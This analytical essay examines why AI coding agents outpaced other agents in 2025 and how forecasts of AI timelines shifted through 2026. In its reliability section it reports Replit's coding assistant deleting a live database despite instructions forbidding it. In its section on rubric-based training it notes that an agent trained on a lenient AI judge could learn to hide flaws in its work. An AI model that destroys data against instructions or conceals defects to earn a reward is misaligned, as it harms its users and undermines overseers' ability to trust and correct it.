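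A mid-2026 report that seems to show Karpathy returning to his old view is probably based on a talk from several years earlier. The Chinese outlet AI寒武纪, in *Karpathy最新Agent观点* ("Karpathy's latest views on agents"), reported him as saying that agents would take a decade to become real products, as self-driving cars had. In the talk he also says that people building agents will probably not need reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI has no lead over independent developers. Neither remark fits 2026, because by December 2025 he was describing reinforcement learning as a major new stage in training models, and the leading coding agents came from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the talk is that old, he was already estimating a decade well before the October interview, and his expected date had been getting later.

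### The October list in December 2026

The four items on Karpathy's list have fared very differently.

| Missing in October 2025 | Situation by December 2026 | Overtaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Agents write most of Karpathy's code, but still guess when they should ask | Largely, in coding |
| Multimodal ability | A model can add pictures of the dishes to a photo of a menu, but the best agent fails most freelance projects, many of them visual | Partly |
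| Computer use | Claude Fable 5 completes 86% of OSWorld's short tasks, but leading models rarely finish the long ones in OSWorld 2.0 | For short tasks |
| Continual learning | Agents can save notes and read them later, but do not normally retrain on their own work | Mostly not |

The improvement in coding did little for the last item. A programmer can record a project's peculiarities in a guidance file that the agent reads every time. This works for facts that someone thinks to write down, such as a client not taking calls before ten, but less well for judgment that people acquire through practice, such as sensing which complaints will turn into lawsuits.

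If Mowshowitz is right that better notes and longer conversations can do most of what continual learning would, a decade was much too long an estimate. A fair test would be to give an agent the same job for six months, with the same model and nobody rewriting its instructions, and see whether it makes fewer mistakes at the end than at the start, as a good intern would.

Karpathy's "march of nines", the slow work of improving reliability beyond 90%, is also largely untested. The best system has only just passed 90% on OSWorld's short tasks, with a score of 90.2%, and the best model scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. The rapid gains of 2026 therefore do not refute his argument.

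Karpathy's ten-year forecast runs until 2035, and he gave no probability or test for when agents would count as working. He was right that agents would not be like employees in 2025. But ignoring coding agents for a few years because of the interview would have proved a mistake within about two months.

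## Why coding agents succeeded before other agents

Coding agents and ChatGPT agent ran on similar language models in 2025, and both lacked most of the abilities that Karpathy listed as missing. Yet programmers kept paying for coding agents, while most people who tried ChatGPT agent soon stopped using it. The technical explanation is that programming gives an agent unusually good ways to find and fix its mistakes. A commercial explanation is that AI companies put most of their effort into coding because developers paid for coding agents. A third explanation is that organizations adapt slowly, regardless of what agents can do.

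### How errors compound

The technical explanation starts from the calculation that Marcus used against agents. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. The number of steps at which its chance of success falls to s is therefore:

n = ln s ÷ ln p

| Success per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps it completes half the time |
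|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | About 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | About 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | About 693 |

Andy Markus, AT&T's chief data officer, said in Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026) that an agent's solution is "only accurate if you're accurate each step of the way". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising the accuracy of each step from 95% to 99% makes the jobs an agent can finish about five times as long, even though the improvement looks small on a test of single steps.

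However, the formula cannot explain why coding agents did better than other agents. Fixing a bug can take 20 steps, so an agent that gets 95% of steps right should fail at it about as often as at a web task of similar length.

A version of the formula fits real agents fairly well. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) assumed a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person, and found that this roughly matched METR's results on software and research tasks. Under this assumption, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks about 70 times shorter than those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, that meant tasks of less than a minute.

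Ord later gave up the idea of a constant failure rate, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had found that agents did better on long tasks, and worse on short ones, than a constant rate implies. But Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this pattern can appear even when each task's failure rate is constant, as long as some tasks are harder than others.

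Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 90%. It completes about 63% of ten-step tasks overall. Squaring that gives 39% for 20 steps, but the agent completes 47%, and most of those are easy tasks. The agent has failed most of the hard tasks by then, which makes it look as if it has become more reliable with practice.

Repeated attempts show that tasks differ in this way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who uses an agent often can learn which jobs to give it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, so they can learn this much faster than someone who uses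 an agent to book one restaurant a week.

### Mistakes that agents repair and mistakes that spread

The formula also assumes that the agent never fixes a mistake. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps, but a test reveals four out of five of these in time for the agent to fix them, only 1% of steps leave a lasting mistake. The chance of completing 20 steps then rises from 36% to 82%, the same improvement as switching to a model that makes a fifth as many mistakes.

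Without such checks, one mistake can lead to others. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns, telling them exactly which number to look up and add at each turn. Most models almost always got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment had less than a 50% chance of having got every total right. When the researchers planted wrong answers earlier in the conversation, the models made more mistakes later. Prompting models to reason step by step did not prevent this, but models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected.

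However, reasoning does not make the steps independent. Two reasoning models that Zhao tested were less accurate on the same opening steps when those steps belonged to a longer task. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of data the models had to read. The formula can therefore underestimate how well agents perform when they receive good feedback and overestimate how well they perform when they do not.

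### Why code suits agents

Programming has many of these checks. In the calendar example, a failing test showed that the agent's first repair was faulty, and the agent wrote another before any customer saw the problem. Version control, which records every change to a project, lets a programmer restore the old code if a fault appears later. Code, error messages and commands are all text, so the agent does not have to work out where to click.

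Coding agents can also get the information they need more easily than other agents. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the document management company Box, said in CXOTalk's *Why Enterprise AI Agents Lag Outside Engineering* that an engineer generally has access to the whole project, so the agent does too, whereas people elsewhere in a company are "constantly asking for permission" to use other departments' data. Engineers also keep up with new AI tools more easily than most employees.

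Levie told Axios that knowledge work is "10 times messier than what engineering workflows look like". The number is a figure of speech, but he gave CXOTalk a good example of the difference. An engineer can run tests to see whether new code broke anything, but no program can compute whether a contract is correct, because that depends partly on what the other side will accept. Box sells software for managing documents, so Levie has an interest in presenting access to them as a major obstacle.

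*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the first paper on time horizons from METR, supports the point about feedback. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed attempts and found that newer agents were much better at adapting to mistakes than older ones, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. Agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to look for information themselves.

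Programming loses some of these advantages once an agent can change a system that customers are using, because restoring old code does not bring back deleted customer records. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it.

### Training on results that a program can check

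Tests also help AI companies train better coding agents. A company takes a real bug, puts a copy of the project on an isolated computer, and has the model try to fix it several times. A program runs the tests after each attempt, giving a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely. The company repeats this with thousands of other bugs, without anyone having to read the code.

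In a November 2025 passage that Willison quoted, Karpathy wrote that whether results can be checked had become the best predictor of what AI can learn to do well. He added that the model must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive a reward. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* presents the same idea as a law, under which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the result is to verify. No one has measured this proportion, so it is a rule of thumb.

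Shopping on a real website does not meet Karpathy's conditions. An agent that practices buying a concert ticket eight times could end up paying for eight tickets, and the website may block it before it finishes. AI companies therefore have to build copies of websites for agents to practice on. SemiAnalysis describes this work as slow and says the companies have largely outsourced it.

Training on tests has weaknesses. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites evidence that the tests in SWE-bench accept some incorrect repairs. *SWE-RM* (2025) points out that automated systems write many of the tests used in training and that no one checks the quality of those tests. A single pass or fail at the end of a long attempt also gives the model little information about which of its choices were good. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from also having the model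 compare its own attempts and rewarding those with better debugging. These weaknesses may help explain why project maintainers would reject about half of the agents' changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

Most work outside programming has no such test. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a review of the field, describes how researchers are instead using rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for grading an answer. The criteria for a contract might be that it limits the client's liability and sets a date for payment. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) train agents with rubrics written by experts in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*.

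Rubrics let agents be trained on more kinds of work, but at the scale of training, another model will usually have to apply them. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge approved almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as human judges did. An agent trained on such a judge's scores could learn to hide flaws in its work instead of avoiding them.

### Purchases, disputes and office work

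The kinds of work companies gave agents in 2025 differ widely in how easily someone can catch and undo a mistake.

| Work | When a mistake becomes visible | How to undo it | Where the necessary information is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | Within minutes, if a test covers it | Restore the old code | Mostly in the project |
| Writing a research report | When a reader checks the source | Correct the sentence | Mostly on the web |
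| Ordering groceries | Often when they arrive | Return them, if the shop allows it | Partly in the customer's head |
| Settling a customer dispute | When the customer complains | Pay compensation, or lose the customer | In company policy and past exceptions to it |
| Preparing a budget | Perhaps months later | Revise decisions based on it | Partly in colleagues' heads |

This order fits the 2025 record fairly well. Coding and research agents, which rank highest, kept their users. Customer service agents did best when they followed narrow procedures with fixed rules, which make mistakes less harmful and reduce the need for unwritten knowledge.

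Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service, running each task five times. In customer service, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, as real customers do. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, while accuracy rose much more.

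That finding needs some caution because the customer service test had only 26 tasks, and the reliability score penalized agents for reaching the same result by a different route, which a customer would hardly notice. The researchers' more useful point is that coding assistants spread despite their mistakes because programmers review the code. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a good assistant, but it would be unacceptable for issuing refunds unsupervised.

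Operator also asked users to approve its purchases, so review alone was not enough to make an agent succeed. Review is worthwhile only when checking the work takes much less time than doing it. This is often true of a bug fix with good tests, but rarely of a five-minute grocery order.

### Whether companies simply invested more in coding

If coding agents pulled ahead because AI companies invested where developers would pay, agents should be best at the work that customers pay most for, and should improve at other work once companies invest in it. Customers did use agents most for coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public programming interface, and no other field for more than a few percent. Counting actions exaggerates coding's lead somewhat, because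 a coding job involves many small ones.

According to Epoch AI, the recent wave of reinforcement learning began with math and coding problems that had checkable answers, then spread to other tasks. By September 2025, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments over the following year.

But companies also worked on computer use. OpenAI released Operator before Codex and hoped that a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users would use Operator's successor. The venture capital firm Wing estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was the largest buyer of practice environments for both coding and computer use. Its estimates don't suggest that Anthropic was interested only in developers.

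Mathematics is a better test, because its answers are easy to check but few customers pay for solutions to contest problems. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that models' time horizons on contest mathematics were similar to those on software, at roughly 50 to 200 minutes. On computer use, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. This favours the technical explanation, although companies may also have worked on mathematics for prestige.

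Epoch AI noted in 2025 that the tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, took people a median of about 112 seconds, yet the best systems completed little more than 40% of them. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind software but improving at a similar rate. By August 2026 agents could complete most of the OSWorld tasks. This is consistent with both explanations, since companies had invested in computer use and a program can easily check OSWorld's results.

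The two causes also reinforce each other. Coding agents worked well enough to sell, and the revenue gave companies a reason to train them further. Office work may now be getting the same attention. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the field for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* and found rapid growth in practice environments for tasks such as using Salesforce and editing spreadsheets.

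### Whether organizations held agents back

Slow organizations do not seem to have been the main obstacle, because in 2025 agents mostly failed even where they did not need a company's approval. Individual subscribers could use ChatGPT agent without asking a manager, but most of those who tried it stopped using it. Agents also failed most of the Remote Labor Index's projects and most of TheAgentCompany's office tasks, and neither test depended on an employer adopting them.

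Levie expects agents to take "years and years" to spread through organizations, but in one of his examples, Box needed a better model rather than a reorganization. Claude Fable completed a task for Box that Claude Opus 4.8 had been unable to do. Levie advises companies to retry almost any failed AI project after six months.

The organizational explanation fits 2026 better. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it, and found that the longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady, without jumps when new models came out, and Anthropic concluded that people were giving agents less independence than the models could handle. Users also needed time to trust the agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced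 users did so in over 40%.

This may suggest that agents are working more independently, but a longer run doesn't prove it, since a faster model can do the same job in less time. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agents run for longer.

Even in coding, the way companies work has limited the gains from agents. Okumura (2026) reports in *Beyond code generation* that faster coding at Dropbox moved the delays to review, testing and release. Chen and Stratton found much the same at the companies they studied, where agents led to more code but little more finished work. Companies can install a coding agent quickly, but changing who reviews the code and when it goes to customers takes much longer.

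Other agents therefore lagged behind coding agents in 2025 mostly because they couldn't do the work, but slow adaptation by organizations matters more as the models improve. The largest gains on freelance projects came after McKinsey's 2026 survey closed in June, so it is too early to know how quickly businesses will adopt the improved agents. Programmers reorganized their work within months of getting dependable agents. If lawyers and accountants take several years to do the same with equally capable agents, Levie will have been right that organizations are slow to adapt.

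## What the 2025 record implies for AI timelines

In late 2025 many people concluded from disappointing agents and models that advanced AI was further off than they had thought. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) recalled that short timelines "swept the AI world" in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. By the end of the year, forecasts put advanced AI even later than they had before those models came out. Karpathy's "decade of agents" was consistent with these longer timelines. Much of this shift reversed during 2026, and by November a well-known forecasting group thought AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

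### Test scores, usefulness and research speed

The forecasts of digital coworkers conflated three quantities: how well AI does on tests, how useful it is at work, and how much it speeds up AI research. One can improve without the others. An agent with excellent test scores may be little use to an insurance office because it doesn't know the clients. The same agent may save an AI company a lot of time, because much of the work there is code that a computer can run and score.

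| Quantity | Evidence from 2025 | What it helps to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ability on tests | Plentiful, from dozens of benchmarks | Which tasks AI will be able to do next |
| Usefulness at work | Fairly good, from usage figures, sales and surveys | When AI will change the wider economy |
| Speedup of AI research | Very little, mainly METR's trial with outside programmers and staff surveys | When AI progress might accelerate sharply |

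Most very short timelines rest on the argument that if AI takes over AI research, progress will accelerate so much that AI soon learns to do everything else, including the office work that agents did badly in 2025. If this argument is right, timelines depend mainly on how close AI is to automating research, and ChatGPT agent's trouble with drop-down menus is weak evidence about that.

### How far a weak year should move a forecast

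A disappointing year is evidence against short timelines only if it would have been less likely in a world where short timelines are correct. Suppose that at the start of 2025 someone sees a 25% chance that AI will automate its own research within a few years. They expect weak web agents in 75% of the futures where this happens and in 80% of the others. After a year of weak web agents, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of:

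(0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.80) ≈ 24%

The forecast has hardly moved. If they had expected weak agents in only 40% of the fast futures, it would have fallen to 14%.

The first calculation is more accurate for consumer agents. ChatGPT agent lost most of its users, which fit the fast scenario in *AI 2027*.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lengthened his timelines in August 2025, although progress had sped up that year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) explained that he had seen a reasonable case for even faster progress, with agents perhaps reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then, which they had not done. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and a longer-run average of 210, but there had been no large jump. Greenblatt therefore thought it about half as likely as before that AI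 would fully automate AI research within three years.

He partly reversed this in 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, largely because agents had become so good at very large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. He also called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", a caution that applies to most forecasts of this kind.

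Some people who expect slow change also rejected the late-2025 inference. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology in the sense that electricity and the internet are. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, before most of the year's results were in. That September, their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warned readers who had adopted this view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it. The argument is mainly about how slowly people and institutions change, so one underwhelming model does little to support it.

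### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

*AI 2027* received four updates in less than a year, so readers can see how much of each change came from new evidence and how much from new calculations.

| Update | Change in dates | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Model's date for full coding automation moves three to five years later | Revised model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and a lower requirement |
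| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods and small adjustments |
| November 2026 | AI able to replace the best AI researchers likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of research speed at Anthropic |

Full coding automation here means an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The November milestone, which the group calls a superhuman AI researcher, is harder to reach because it also requires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

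AI Futures Project's December change to its forecast came more from better modeling than from new evidence. With typical settings, the group's old model had put a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and the new one put it in 2032. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes most of the difference to a less optimistic treatment of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Evidence from 2025 did play some part, since METR's first trial had led the group to cut its estimate of that early speedup.

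The forecasters' own estimates changed less than the model's. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model. When that model's forecast was December 2028, his own median was 2030, and he later moved it to mid-2032. He gave a 10% chance that full coding automation would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. Kokotajlo deferred to the new model against his own instinct that "gosh darn it, we just aren't more than 5 years away".

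News coverage made the change look bigger. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and eWeek presented the change as reassuring in *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. The AI Futures Project objected that several articles had compared the most likely year in its old forecast with the median of its new one. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 30% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and 2029 a 10% chance, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029, so a reporter who confuses the two will report a two-year delay even though the forecast has not changed.

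The April update was based more on evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites results for three new models, a new version of METR's test and the rapid growth of Claude Code's revenue. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had thought full coding automation would require an 80% time horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he lowered this to one year.

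His switch to faster growth probably moved the forecast more than his lower requirement did. Going from a horizon of one hour to three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes about 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at 5.5 months each and 50 months at four months each. Lowering the requirement to one working year saves only another six months. The group's model is more complicated than this simple calculation, and its dates moved less. The faster growth came partly from a change in measurement, because METR's new test showed a faster trend than the old one.

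In August the group turned to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The simplest version of the method assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the wait for full coding automation is:

Months = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift now, U is the uplift at full coding automation, and d is the number of months u − 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which give about 21 months until full coding automation. The result depends heavily on u, for which AI Futures Project had estimates from 1.04 to 4.

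| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Full coding automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's second trial | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 | Autumn 2027 |

Using a survey of enthusiastic employees instead of a trial that probably missed many of the best uses of AI therefore moves the forecast date by more than two and a half years. The forecast had come to depend on research speed, the most poorly measured quantity in 2025.

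Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the settings for all three. They admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before choosing his uplift settings.

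The forecasters said many factors had influenced their change in November, but the biggest single one was METR's report on Anthropic. If progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed and AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration, the speedup from AI was about 1.7 times (2^0.8). Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

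Lifland and colleagues projected the new figure forward in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. They published quickly and warned of possible errors. They could not establish why their model had been so wrong in August, which is a reason to be wary of its new dates too.

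METR also said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, the same calculation gives a speedup from AI of only about 1.2, which is what one version of the forecasters' model assumes for May. METR's estimate also covers only one company. The forecasters want AI companies to pause or slow down, so they have a reason to stress urgency, though in December they were just as willing to publish later dates. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a serious pause would leave the forecast for 2027 untested.

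### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

Patel, who had interviewed Karpathy, spent much of 2025 arguing that models were becoming impressive faster than they were becoming useful. In March he said that AI's economic effect was limited by its usefulness rather than its price, according to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel on AI acceleration, the missing ChatGPT moment for agents* (2025). Models cost very little to run, yet call centers still had all their staff. He thought this was because models lacked basic abilities to learn on the job. In a July interview with the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040.

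By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he also expected AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Some of his reasons were direct evidence of faster research. Besides METR's report, he cited Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, daily spending on coding agents by the top tenth of users among researchers rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in one summer. The spending shows how much these researchers value agents, but it doesn't measure what they discovered with them.

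The rest of the case is an analogy with mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved the problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand new concepts, whereas an AI company mainly wants any method that trains a better model, and it can test each one by experiment. AI is already very good at searching patiently and combining ideas from neighbouring fields, so it should be able to achieve a lot in AI research with those skills.

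AI research may be easier to check than a legal contract but still much harder to check than a theorem. A computer can check a proof with little compute, but testing a promising change to a training recipe may require a large and expensive experiment, and a change that helps a small model may not help a big one.

Patel still does not think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, an idea he called "totally wrong" in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). But he now expects AI to improve AI research first and to gain the missing abilities as a result. The conclusions he drew from 2025 about agents in offices can therefore still be true, although he no longer thinks they imply a long wait.

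His conversion supports the AI Futures Project's less than an independent one would, because Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped with significant parts of the essay, and both conversions rely on the same METR report.

### How other forecasters did

The writer Benjamin Todd found that forecasts made in 2025 tended to underestimate AI progress, which is evidence against the view that people expect too much of AI. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it.

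| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
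| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | No (most forecasters) | No |

Forecasters made their largest errors on test scores and smaller ones on use at work, and most correctly expected little effect on the wider economy. Someone could therefore have badly underestimated AI's abilities and still have been right about its effects so far. The table includes no measure of the speed of AI research.

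Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He blames some of his other errors on uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. His forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

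Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. This fits some forecasts about AI's abilities and revenue but understates the delay for several about work. Under the rule, Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code should have come true by September 2026, but the industry as a whole was almost certainly still well short by then.

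### The case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, knows about the same advances but expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagree about what happens when a company has much better AI researchers but roughly the same computers and data. Kokotajlo thinks the AI would probably use these resources efficiently enough to speed up progress a lot, and that weaknesses such as needing too much data would soon disappear. Erdil sees too little evidence that this feedback could produce about ten years of progress in six months.

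The twofold acceleration in METR's evidence from Anthropic shows that AI can already help a great deal, but it does not settle the question of an intelligence explosion. For that, each improvement would have to speed up the next, for a long time, without a matching increase in computing power.

Erdil has another reason for expecting a long transition. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 Metacast interview, he and Tamay Besiroglu argued that the Industrial Revolution required not just horsepower but also changes in farming, transport, law, finance and where people lived, and that very clever AI would likewise be one part of a bigger change. If the title reflected Erdil's own view, his forecast date has moved about 15 years closer since then.

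In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change. Even if AI found promising drugs much faster, for example, patients would still wait years for clinical trials unless someone also reformed the trials. The essay also announces their new research organization, which will study such bottlenecks.

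They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This challenges Patel's analogy directly but not decisively, since a company can profit from an agent that improves its training recipe even if the agent could never write a good paper. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

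AI could still bring enormous change at a later date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, used deliberately cautious assumptions and still predicted that AI would do over 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output grew at least 300-fold by 2035. The difference between 2027 and 2032 matters a great deal to a business planning for the next two years, but it might not change a government's decision about whether to prepare at all.

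Erdil and Kokotajlo ended their discussion with predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
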